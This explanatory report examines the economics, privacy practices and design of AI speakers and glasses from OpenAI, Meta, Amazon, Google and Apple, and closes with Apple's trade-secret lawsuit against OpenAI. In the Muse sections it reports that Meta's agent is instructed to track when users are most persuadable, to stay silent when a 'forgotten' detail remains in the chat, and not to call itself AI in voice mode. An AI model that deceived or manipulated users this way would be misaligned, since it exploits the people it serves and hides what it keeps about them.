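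- The price is what the customer pays, before sales tax.
- The cost of making and selling covers parts, assembly, shipping, the shop's share, returns and repairs under warranty.
- Months of use run from the first day until the owner stops using the device.
- Monthly income is money the company would not have received without the device, such as a new subscription or a commission on a purchase.
- Monthly cost is the inference cost of the requests the device adds, plus its share of servers, software updates and customer support.

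The formula leaves out development costs. OpenAI's hardware group has more than 400 people, who would cost $80 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. That is $80 per speaker if OpenAI sells a million in a year, or $8 if it sells ten million.

### Three cases for a $350 speaker

The $350 price used here is the middle of the range Bloomberg reported for OpenAI's speaker. OpenAI has not published its costs, so the other numbers are assumptions: owners use the speaker for 36 months, ordinary conversation and upkeep cost $1 a month, and each agent task costs 25 cents.

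In the first case, OpenAI spends $250 to make and sell the speaker, and the buyer uses the free version of ChatGPT without an agent:

$350 − $250 + 36 × ($0 − $1) = $64.

This small profit shrinks the longer the speaker lasts. If OpenAI's speaker stayed in use for ten years, as some of the first Google Home speakers have, OpenAI would lose $20 on it.

In the second case, the speaker costs $350 to make and sell, perhaps because the moving parts are expensive, so OpenAI earns nothing on the sale. But the speaker persuades its buyer to start a $20 subscription on OpenAI's website, where no app store takes a commission. The buyer gives an agent 20 tasks a month, which brings the monthly cost to $6:

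$350 − $350 + 36 × ($20 − $6) = $504.

This is by far the best result, but it depends on the buyer continuing to pay. If the buyer cancels after a year and uses the free version for the remaining two years, the profit falls to $144.

In the third case, the speaker costs $250 again, but the buyer already subscribes to ChatGPT. OpenAI would have received the $20 anyway, so the speaker adds costs but no monthly income. The table counts only tasks that the owner would not otherwise have given ChatGPT on a phone or computer.

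| Extra agent tasks a month | Monthly cost | Result over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2 | Profit of $28 |
| 20 | $6 | Loss of $116 |
| 60 | $16 | Loss of $476 |

OpenAI would break even at about seven extra tasks a month. Beyond that, the more useful people found the speaker, the more money OpenAI would lose, unless it limited tasks or charged extra for them.

Many of the first buyers may fit the third case, because people who already pay for ChatGPT are the most likely to spend $350 on a speaker for it. If the speaker costs $350 to make and sell and every owner adds 20 tasks a month, OpenAI earns $504 from each new subscriber and loses $216 on each existing one. It breaks even if three in ten buyers are new subscribers.

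Cheaper computing would help. Zuckerberg told investors in October that he expected Muse to use computing more than ten times as efficiently within a year, according to a translation of the call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会：一年内算力效率将提升十倍 数年内实现高额盈利* (2026). If OpenAI made the same improvement and an agent task cost 2.5 cents, even the owner who adds 60 tasks a month would yield a $10 profit. But people might ask for more and longer tasks if they were cheaper.

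Muse is not yet profitable because it needs so much computing, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026). Zuckerberg gave this as one reason Meta had released it only in the United States and Canada. He did not say what Muse costs per user, so outsiders cannot tell whether 25 cents a task is too high or too low.

### How Amazon lost money on Echo

Amazon lost more than $25 billion on its devices business between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in July 2024. Losses exceeded $5 billion in 2018 and $6 billion in 2019, according to the report, which Kanebridge News republished as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*.

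These losses cover Kindles, Fire TV Sticks and video doorbells as well as Echo speakers, and the report does not give a figure for Echo alone. They also include the cost of staff. The devices business had more than 15,000 employees at its peak, who would have cost $3 billion a year at $200,000 each. Salaries may therefore explain much of the losses, and OpenAI should find losses on that scale easier to avoid because its hardware group is much smaller.

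Amazon generally sold Echos at or below cost. Dave Limp, who ran the devices business, said in 2019 that "we make money when people actually use the device." Amazon used a measure called downstream impact to estimate how much a device's owner went on to spend elsewhere at the company. This approach worked well for the Kindle, because people who buy an e-reader usually buy books for it. Ring doorbells were profitable too, and more than half of their buyers bought a security subscription.

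The measure worked badly for the Echo. Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the speaker to shop, but declined to say how much they bought. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said the speakers did not bring in meaningful sales. Amazon also tried playing ads through the speakers, but the ads bothered people, so it limited them.

Amazon's teams could also use downstream impact to count the same money twice. If someone bought an Echo and a Fire TV Stick and then joined Prime, both teams could claim part of the Prime fee. OpenAI could make a similar mistake by crediting its speaker with subscriptions that people already had. In the third case, counting an existing $20-a-month subscription would turn the $116 loss at 20 tasks into an apparent profit of $604.

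Andy Jassy, who became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, often asked teams to show how they would become profitable without relying on this measure. The new Echo Dot's higher price is consistent with that, though more expensive components may also have contributed. Amazon does not publish separate results for devices, so it is unclear whether the business still loses money.

Limp's strategy is riskier with Alexa+ because heavy use without purchases now costs Amazon more. Language models make each request more expensive to process, whereas requests to the old Alexa cost so little that frequent use did no harm even if it led to no purchases.

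### Reality Labs' results

Reality Labs is the Meta division that makes its smart glasses. Meta (2026) reported results for the second quarter and the first half of the year, and subtracting one from the other gives the first-quarter figures. The third-quarter figures come from 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $402 million | $4.03 billion |
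| Second | $431 million | $4.62 billion |
| Third | $443 million | $4.13 billion |

Reality Labs lost about $10 for every dollar of revenue over these nine months. Its total losses were approaching $88 billion by mid-year, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026).

It is hard to tell from these numbers what Meta earns or loses on a pair of glasses, because the division covers virtual and augmented reality hardware, software and content, including Quest headsets. It is also preparing virtual reality glasses that will go on sale for $1,299.99 in spring 2027, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Lower Quest sales reduced the division's revenue by 6% in the third quarter, even though revenue from AI glasses grew strongly.

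EssilorLuxottica, Meta's partner, appears to receive much of what people pay for the glasses. Its third-quarter revenue from wearables, including its hearing glasses, exceeded Reality Labs' revenue from all its products. OpenAI would split revenue similarly if it made glasses with an eyewear company.

Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, which implies a loss of $5.2 billion to $6.2 billion in the fourth quarter. Meta probably sells the most glasses in that quarter, so the forecast gives no sign that higher sales bring the division closer to profit. However, advertising and product launches also raise the division's costs then.

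Meta forecasts a smaller loss of about $15 billion for 2027. Part of the improvement should come from lower spending, since Meta plans to move investment from Reality Labs to AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

Zuckerberg also expects subscriptions to help. He told investors that Meta does not price its hardware to make large profits and hopes to earn money from the software instead. The Decoder describes two Meta AI subscriptions, at $7.99 and $19.99 a month, as a way to offset the hardware losses. But if Meta reached its target of 6.8 million monthly wearable users and all of them bought the more expensive plan, it would receive $1.6 billion a year before inference costs, or about 11% of the loss it forecasts for 2027.

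### Memory prices

The AI boom has also made consumer hardware more expensive to build. Memory manufacturers are prioritizing AI servers, which leaves less memory for phones, according to Shu's *AI capacity crunch drives up consumer tech costs, deepening China's deflation* (2026). Huawei, Oppo, Xiaomi and Apple have raised the prices of some phones. OpenAI's own data centers add to the memory shortage.

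Wang (2026) reported in *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* that phone makers had already cut back on cheap and mid-range models by July. They still hoped worldwide phone shipments would fall by less than 10% in 2026. By November, shipments of the main processors in phones were expected to fall nearly 20% for the year, according to Wang (2026) in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*. Phone shipments may not have fallen as far, because manufacturers can use up processors they bought earlier.

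The memory shortage was still squeezing computer and phone makers in late November, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor price surge* (2026). Liu (2026), in *Chip inflation drives phone prices higher, clouds 2027 demand*, expects memory to stay expensive through at least 2027. OpenAI's speaker, and possibly its phone, would go on sale during that period.

The phone would be much more exposed to a rise in memory prices. If memory tripled from $4 to $12 a gigabyte, a speaker with 2 gigabytes, which runs its AI model in the cloud, would cost $16 more to make, and a phone with 16 gigabytes would cost $128 more. OpenAI could absorb the increase on a $350 speaker and still keep most of the $100 margin assumed in the first case. On a phone, it would probably have to raise the price or use less memory, and less memory would limit the models the phone could run.

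Established companies can handle the shortage more easily. Samsung makes memory as well as phones, and Apple buys so much that suppliers have good reason to keep it as a customer. OpenAI buys a lot of computing power for its data centers, but has no record of ordering parts for millions of phones.

### Where the other income comes from

A company can sell a device at a low profit, or even a loss, if the device brings in money later. The five companies have different ways of earning that money.

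| Company | Income that devices can support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Prime membership and shopping | Speakers have led to little shopping |
| Google | Advertising and Google Home Premium subscriptions | Ads are hard to fit into spoken answers |
| Apple | Profit on the hardware and sales of its services | Higher prices limit the number of buyers |
| Meta | Advertising, AI subscriptions and planned commissions on Muse purchases | Muse is not yet profitable |
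| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions and possibly hardware profits or purchase commissions | Many likely buyers may already subscribe |

Apple depends least on what happens after the sale. In its 2025 financial year, it kept more than a third of its product revenue after paying to make the products. At that margin, Apple would have about $100 from each $299 HomeView for development, marketing and profit. Apple does not publish margins for individual products, so the HomeView's may be higher or lower.

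Meta can afford to wait much longer than OpenAI for a return on its devices. More than 97% of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, and its apps made an operating profit of $23.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Reality Labs lost about a fifth of that amount. OpenAI has no comparable profit to support an unsuccessful device.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, but a speaker without a screen would have to read them aloud. Amazon's experience suggests that owners would dislike this. A spoken ad interrupts everyone in the room and is harder to skip than an ad on a phone.

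Commissions on purchases made by agents look more promising. Zuckerberg says more than 10 million people set up Muse in its first six weeks and over a quarter of its users shop with it. Their average order is above $200, and Meta plans to charge merchants a small commission. Under the assumptions above, a 2% commission on one $200 order a month would earn OpenAI $4, enough to pay for 12 agent tasks and the speaker's upkeep. That would remove much of the problem with existing subscribers, but only if stores allow the agent to shop there. Amazon does not allow Muse to do so.

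Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. In the United States, the apps bring in hundreds of dollars per user each year. At a 2% commission, a user would have to place 50 orders of $200 for Meta to earn $200, so most people would not shop enough to reach that level through commissions alone. The forecast also counts revenue from Muse users on Meta's other apps, some of which may be advertising revenue that Meta would have received anyway.

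### Whether a device keeps people subscribed

OpenAI could still profit from selling speakers to existing subscribers if owning one made them less likely to cancel. This is the financial side of Forlini and Herrera's case for hardware.

Suppose serving a subscriber on phones and computers costs OpenAI $5 a month, leaving $15 of the $20 fee. To recover the $116 loss from an owner who adds 20 agent tasks a month, the speaker would have to keep that person subscribed about eight months longer. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months, and adding eight months would mean cutting the monthly cancellation rate to about 3.6%. For an owner who adds 60 tasks a month, the speaker would have to extend the subscription by almost 32 months.

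A speaker could plausibly help OpenAI keep some subscribers, since switching to another one means setting up the home again. But owners can cancel their subscription and keep the speaker, and they have little reason to keep paying if the free version of ChatGPT still answers questions and plays music on it. OpenAI could reserve Dots for subscribers, which would give them more reason to stay but make a $350 speaker less attractive to everyone else.

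People who buy a ChatGPT speaker probably like ChatGPT more than other subscribers do and might have stayed without it, so a lower cancellation rate among them would not prove the argument. OpenAI could test it by offering a large discount on the speaker to a random selection of subscribers, then comparing the cancellation rate of everyone who received the offer with that of a similar group who did not. If the first group canceled less over the next year or two, the speaker would be the likely cause. The comparison should also continue through a period when a competitor has a clearly better model, because OpenAI would then most need its hardware to keep people from leaving.

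None of the five companies appears to have published such a test. Amazon's figure for Ring shows that many people will start a subscription for a device that needs one, but not how long they keep it. A doorbell subscription also pays for storing video from the front door, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber can use the same assistant on a phone.

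## What the devices record and how they are designed to behave

Subscribers are less likely to cancel an assistant that knows their household well or that they have grown fond of. To offer either, OpenAI would need to put a microphone, and perhaps a camera, in places where many people would rather not have one.

### From a remark in the kitchen to a stored fact

A phone app mostly receives what its user chooses to type, say or photograph. Once a smart speaker is active, it also picks up other sounds nearby, such as guests talking. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), a "voice interaction" includes background sound and anything the glasses record after activating by mistake.

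Glasses with a camera also record whatever is in front of the wearer, including other people's faces and bank cards. If the wearer includes muscle signals from Meta's wristband in a bug report, Meta stores the signals until the wearer deletes them or closes the account, according to Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026).

An assistant turns what it records into memory in a few steps. Suppose someone cooking says, "Mom's having her knee done on the 12th." Software converts the sound to text, and a language model selects the date as worth keeping and writes a short note. When the cook asks a week later which weekend is free for a trip, the system searches its notes and gives the model the relevant ones along with the question. The company may have deleted the recording by then, but the note about the mother remains, even though she may never have spoken to the device.

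A device that recorded all day would collect much more. If a pendant ran for 12 hours, and people near it spoke for a quarter of that time at 150 words a minute, it would record:

720 minutes × 0.25 × 150 words = 27,000 words a day.

That is nearly 10 million words a year, or about 60 megabytes as plain text, so a company would not need to delete them to save on storage costs.

### The files Muse keeps

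TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analyzes the internal instructions of Muse, the Meta agent the Charm was built to reach. Muse already updates pages every hour about its user and the people who come up in the user's chats, messages and email. The pages record how these people met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Muse also infers goals the user has not stated and notes which prompts work best. One example in the instructions is a user who "responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

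People who have never used Muse can therefore appear in several of their friends' files. Meta did not dispute the findings. It told TIME that Muse remembers information users choose to share about others so that it can be helpful. Meta says it does not give the data to its advertising system. Users can read and export the files, which is how the instructions became known, though it is unclear how many users know they can do this.

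Meta says users can tell Muse to forget something. But the message in which they mentioned it may stay in the chat, and Muse has instructions not to point this out. Muse agents also pass on general lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta uses these lessons to improve the product. The company planned to offer encryption by the end of 2026 that would prevent even its own staff from accessing users' data.

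*Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Muse lists 31 types of data in its privacy disclosures, the second-highest number among AI apps compared by the security company Surfshark. The ranking is based on the number of categories rather than the amount of data, and an agent that shops and handles email needs more categories than a chatbot does. A more concrete problem, reported by TechSpot, is that Meta had to suspend sharing in Muse after sensitive documents turned up in shared chats.

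### Storage, review and training

Companies revise their privacy terms often, so the table gives a date for each set. Google's terms are those for the Gemini app, and the terms for Gemini for Home may differ in some details. OpenAI has published no terms for its speaker, so the table shows its terms for voice conversations in ChatGPT.

| Product and date of terms | What the company keeps | How long | Human reviewers | Use in training |
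|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's glasses, United States, 2025 | Voice recordings and transcripts by default; images used with Meta AI | Voice up to one year; accidental recordings up to 90 days after detection | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's glasses, Britain, October 2026 | Transcripts and images used with Meta AI; voice recordings if the user agrees | Not specified in the main terms | Yes, for stored recordings | Yes |
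| Muse Charm, December 2026 | Muse's notes and files; meeting audio | Meta has not said how long it keeps meeting audio | Unclear | De-identified lessons improve Muse |
| Alexa, 2025 | Voice recordings by default, and transcripts | Until the user deletes them, or 3 or 18 months; without saved recordings, transcripts for 30 days | Yes, for a small sample | Yes |
| Gemini app, 2025 | Conversations | 18 months by default; up to three years if a person has reviewed them | Yes | Yes, unless the user turns activity off |
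| ChatGPT voice, 2025 | Audio and transcripts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, in some cases | Text unless the user opts out; audio only if the user agrees |

Meta's rules on storing voice recordings from the same glasses differ by country. In the United States, it stores them by default, and owners can no longer refuse, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, though they can still delete recordings one by one. Under the terms Meta (2026) introduced in Britain on October 12, storage is optional and the assistant works without it, so Meta evidently does not need the recordings to run the service.

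Even in Britain, Meta uses transcripts and images from the assistant to develop its AI. Its legal basis there is "legitimate interests," which does not require consent but gives people a right to object.

The training value of this material to OpenAI is hard to judge, because a billion people already give it text and speech through ChatGPT. A speaker in the home would add overlapping voices, children and kitchen noise, which could help OpenAI reduce GPT-Live's difficulty in telling who is talking to whom. But if OpenAI kept its present rule on audio, it could train only on recordings that users volunteered. Memory may be worth more to the company, since a ChatGPT that has stored details such as a family member's knee operation is more useful to that household than a rival that has not.

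### The setting Amazon removed

A company can also change what a device sends after people have bought it. On March 28, 2025, Amazon removed an Alexa setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings." When the setting was on, the Echo converted speech to text itself and sent only the text, so Amazon did not receive the speaker's voice or any background conversation.

Amazon said Alexa's new generative features relied on the processing power of its cloud. It said fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting, and that people could still have Amazon delete their recordings after processing. Only American owners of three Echo models could choose the setting, so its low use is weak evidence of low demand. Customers who told Amazon not to save recordings also lost Alexa's ability to recognize individual voices.

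The technical argument has some merit, because newer voice models use tone and timing that a transcript leaves out, but it does not explain why Amazon removed the setting for people who were content with the old Alexa. OpenAI could make a similar change to its speaker with one software update.

### Contract workers and the glasses

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Kenya at Sama, an outsourcing company that labeled data for Meta's AI, had watched footage from Meta's glasses. Some described clips of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and others had seen financial information. One worker thought the people in the videos did not know, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording" (Fortune, 2026).

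Meta replied that its privacy policy discloses such reviews and that it first filters the data to protect privacy, according to WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026). Meta also says it automatically blurs faces and license plates when someone asks the assistant about a scene. A lawsuit that followed the investigation alleges that some workers still saw identifiable faces. Both accounts could be true, since a filter that caught 99% of faces would still miss 10,000 in every million. Blurring faces also does little to protect the privacy of someone filmed in their own bathroom.

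Fortune attributed the footage to users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. But the American terms that Meta (2025) had put into effect the previous October let it use images and recordings from the assistant to improve its models without an opt-in, though they require one for certain analytics. A wearer could have agreed to this by accepting the terms and asking the assistant a question.

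Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to a BBC report summarized in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). That removed one group of reviewers, but Meta's terms still provide for human review. By November, Sama, which had also worked for OpenAI, was liquidating, which it blamed on lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

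In 2019 the press revealed that people working for Amazon, Google and Apple were listening to recordings from the companies' voice assistants, including some made by accident. Apple agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri, without admitting wrongdoing. The practice is more invasive with video, and OpenAI will have to decide whether anyone may watch what its reported camera records.

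### People who did not buy the device

On August 31, 2026, the plaintiffs expanded their lawsuit against Meta to cover bystanders. They argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let strangers overseas inspect the recording or to let Meta build it into its AI (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). The complaint alleges that Meta violated the privacy of "millions" of bystanders (Dupré, 2026, *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*). Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them. Some users have since sued over intimate footage of themselves (MediaPost, 2026, *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses*).

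Meta's main protection for bystanders is a white light on the frame of its glasses. According to Meta (2026), the light blinks briefly for a photo and continuously for a video, and has no off switch. Since the second generation, covering the light has disabled the camera. In July 2026 Meta announced an update that also disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has damaged the light.

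These measures help prevent secret filming, but they leave gaps. Someone standing behind the wearer cannot see the light. Meta describes the light as a signal that the wearer is capturing something for their gallery. It does not say in that description whether the light also blinks when the wearer asks the assistant about a scene, which produces an image that never reaches the gallery. The light also doesn't indicate what happens to the footage later.

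Limitless, the pendant maker that Meta bought in 2025, was stricter with its customers, requiring them to notify everyone they recorded and get their consent. Its pendant also had a white light, but Liou warned owners in *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording* that the light was "not enough."

According to *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Meta was reportedly already testing its "supersensing" glasses when it announced the update. A light that stayed on all day on those glasses would soon mean nothing to the people around the wearer.

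Glasses without cameras avoid most of these problems, and Meta's new audio-only Ray-Bans may reassure people in a changing room. But they still have microphones, so they don't help people who don't want their voices recorded. For images that people show the assistant, Techsponential suggests using them only to answer the question, never for training, and never letting a person see them. Meta could then keep the feature that wearers like, though it would give up the training data.

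### What the law requires

U.S. federal law allows a conversation to be recorded if one participant consents, but California and about ten other states generally require everyone's consent for private conversations. A device that activates by mistake may record a conversation without anyone's consent. Illinois also requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face or voice, and lets people sue for $1,000 or more. If OpenAI's speaker recognizes faces, as one report suggests, scanning a guest in an Illinois home without written consent could violate that law.

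The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mostly does not apply to people who take photos for private use. A company that processes those photos for its own purposes still needs a legal basis. The people in the photos also have rights, but bystanders can hardly object to a recording they do not know about.

Children pose the hardest privacy problem for a speaker. US law requires an online service to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13 if it is aimed at them or knows they use it. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million after the government accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings too long. Under rules that took full effect in April 2026, a company generally also needs separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to others for training AI.

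Meta bars children under 13 from using its glasses, but wearers can still record them. A similar ban would make little sense for a family speaker, since the whole household can talk to it. ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, so OpenAI will need either accounts for younger children or a reliable way to recognize and ignore them.

### A speaker that seems alive

Besides moving, OpenAI's speaker is supposed to have a personality. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources described it as "human-like" and said it would become more personal and proactive over time. Being proactive could mean starting conversations, or only flashing a light when a flight is late.

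Quiroz-Gutierrez compares it to ElliQ, a device for older people that Intuition Robotics released in 2022. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp that moves, and it prompts its owner several times a day with a joke or a question. It also tracks appointments and health measurements. A device that speaks first is clearly useful to someone who lives alone and forgets their pills, but it may irritate a family at dinner.

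Meta is already designing its AI to encourage users to become attached to it. According to TIME, Muse's instructions direct it to strengthen its relationship with the user by picking up on inside jokes and memorable phrases. They include the lines "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, they forbid it from calling itself "AI" or mentioning that it lacks emotions. Meta lets owners of the Charm choose their agent's name, look and voice.

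EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* warns that even the word "agent" can mislead people into thinking the software has a duty to act in their interest. The warning is fair for a product that learns when its user is easiest to persuade and will earn a commission on purchases.

California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law exempts voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A speaker that just sets timers and plays music clearly qualifies, but OpenAI's probably would not if it turns out as Bloomberg describes.

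### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on attachment. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. Within each group, some people discussed personal matters, some discussed impersonal ones, and the rest chose their own topics.

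The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down. Voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but that advantage shrank among people who used ChatGPT a lot, especially with the neutral voice. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones.

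Across all the groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to end the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This does not show that ChatGPT caused the difference, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random but not the amount of use. Someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using one. Participants averaged only a little over five minutes a day, which suggests that most did what the researchers had asked and stopped. They also had to open ChatGPT themselves. A kitchen speaker that starts conversations could easily raise daily use, perhaps into the range where the benefit of voice faded, but nobody has tested this.

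Strong attachment appears to be rare but not negligible. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 1.5 million people if ChatGPT had a billion weekly users. The rate could be higher among people who buy a speaker with a personality.

### Later trials and a robotic seal

In newer trials with about 3,500 people, Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behavior more directly, adjusting the model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager for a relationship (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). People liked a moderately eager model best and became most attached to it, but a month of regular use brought no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health. So a company that tuned its assistant for popularity could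 increase users' attachment without benefiting them.

In another study by Li, Folk and colleagues, first-year students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or keeping a very short diary. Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, but texting the chatbot had about the same effect as keeping the diary.

These trials used screens, so studies of social robots, which are built for company rather than chores, are more informative about devices that move. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) tested a furry robot called PARO with 415 residents of Australian care homes. For ten weeks, some residents received the working robot, some the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and some only their usual care.

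Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the inactive one. Both seals improved some measures of mood compared with usual care, but the working seal did better than the inactive one only at holding people's attention. The residents had dementia and PARO does not converse, so the result may not apply to a household speaker. Still, it suggests that movement could make OpenAI's device more engaging without making it more beneficial.

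A device that people become attached to also depends on the company behind it. In December 2024 the startup Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would probably stop working. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend. OpenAI is much larger, but it can also suddenly change the character of an AI that people are attached to. When it replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the old model back within days.

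### Who stands to benefit

These devices can be especially useful to people with disabilities. A blind person can ask Meta's glasses to read a letter, or call a volunteer through Be My Eyes and show them a street crossing, while keeping both hands free for a cane and a door. Someone who cannot hold a phone or type benefits more from a good voice assistant than most of its reviewers do. Meta is also adding a paid hearing feature to its glasses, according to Techsponential.

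There is also evidence that talking to software can temporarily relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. New York State has given ElliQ to hundreds of older residents and reported that 95% found it helped with loneliness. The state's evaluation had no comparison group, and people who disliked the idea could decline the device.

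These results are compatible with the less encouraging month-long trials, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without giving them more friends by the end of the month. For a housebound person with few visitors, a better evening may be reason enough to want the device, while a teenager who could be out with friends has more to lose by using it.

Blind people, who benefit most from the glasses, may also reveal the most private information through them. A sighted person can keep a bank statement out of the camera's view, but a blind person who needs it read aloud has to show it to the camera. Strict limits on storage and human review would therefore matter most to blind customers.

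Altman and Ive also present their device as a calmer alternative to the phone. Setting a timer by voice avoids the notifications that can turn a glance at a phone into 20 minutes of scrolling. But a speaker cannot show photos or maps, and people who already own an Echo have not given up their phones. OpenAI could test whether its speaker reduces phone use by measuring how long buyers use their phones before and after they get it, if they agreed to this additional data collection.

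## Suppliers, staff and lawsuits

All of this depends on OpenAI getting the device made. The only hardware it has sold is a keypad it developed with a keyboard company, and a portable speaker with moving parts is much harder to manufacture. OpenAI has hired hundreds of people from Apple and approached companies that supply Apple. Apple is now suing OpenAI, alleging that it took trade secrets as well as employees.

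### From a prototype to a million speakers

A prototype shows that a design can work once. Engineers can machine its case from a block of metal, print the plastic parts and spend a day adjusting the motor. But a factory that makes a million speakers a year, running 20 hours a day for 250 days, has to finish one every 18 seconds. Getting from the first prototype to that pace often takes a year or more. OpenAI has not published its own schedule, so the stages and quantities below are typical figures for consumer electronics.

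| Stage | What happens | Typical quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Engineers build the device by hand to find out whether the idea works | A few to dozens |
| Engineering test run | They assemble near-final parts and look for faults in the circuits and the fit | Dozens to hundreds |
| Tooling | Toolmakers cut steel molds and build equipment for the assembly line | One or more sets |
| Design test run | Engineers drop, heat and soak devices made with those tools | Hundreds |
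| Certification | Laboratories test the radio, the battery and electrical safety | A handful |
| Production test run | Workers run the real assembly line to find out what goes wrong at speed | Hundreds to thousands |
| Volume production | The factory raises its output week by week | Thousands a day |

The stages overlap, and a late change can send a product back to an earlier one. A steel mold for a plastic case may take two or three months to make. If the case wall turns out too thin, the toolmaker can cut more steel from the mold, but a wall that is too thick requires welding metal back in or making a new mold. Replacing the battery or the antenna after certification can mean repeating the tests.

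Small defects also add up on an assembly line. Suppose each speaker goes through 50 steps and each step succeeds 99.5% of the time:

0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.78.

More than a fifth of the speakers would need repairs or be scrapped. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, the share would fall to about 5%. Engineers who have launched products know which steps tend to fail, and often what not to try, such as a glue that softens in a hot car. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) lists this "negative know-how" among the company's trade secrets.

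A first-time hardware maker also needs experienced suppliers, which have good reason to favor a customer that buys hundreds of millions of parts over a newcomer. Apple says it invests in components and production capacity years in advance and often designs the machines its suppliers use. OpenAI could therefore sign a contract with one of Apple's suppliers and still be unable to use some of the equipment.

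Apple says OpenAI engaged Luxshare and Goertek, two established Apple suppliers, for components in 2025, and announced a production partnership with Foxconn, which assembles the iPhone. But the partnership announced that November was for data-center equipment, so it is weak evidence about the speaker. Press reports have since linked Luxshare and a Foxconn subsidiary to OpenAI's phone. Some overlap with Apple's suppliers is hard to avoid, because few companies can assemble complicated electronics by the million and many of them already work for Apple.

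### What Apple alleges

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its subsidiary io Products, its hardware chief Tang Tan, and electrical engineer Chang Liu in federal court in San Jose, California. Apple accuses all four of misappropriating trade secrets, and also accuses Tan and Liu of breaking the confidentiality agreements they signed as Apple employees. The agreement that put ChatGPT in Siri is not part of the case.

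Liu worked at Apple for more than eight years and left for OpenAI in January 2026. Apple says he kept a work laptop and discovered in February that a software bug still let him into its shared files. He allegedly wrote "LOL" and "so funny" about this to Alyssa Peng, who still worked at Apple, and then downloaded dozens of confidential files while developing hardware for OpenAI. One presentation explained how Apple makes and tests circuit boards and which equipment can diagnose which faults, information that would help any company get through its first test runs.

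Apple also alleges that Liu told Peng which confidential material to study for her OpenAI interview and how to copy files without alerting the security team. Peng, who joined OpenAI in April, is not a defendant.

Tan spent 24 years at Apple, where he became head of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Apple says he used its internal code names to question job candidates about unreleased products, and told them to bring parts such as batteries and circuit boards to interviews for "show and tell." One candidate wrote that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office." Tan also allegedly had an internal document about Apple's security checks on departing staff, which OpenAI shared with recruits before they resigned.

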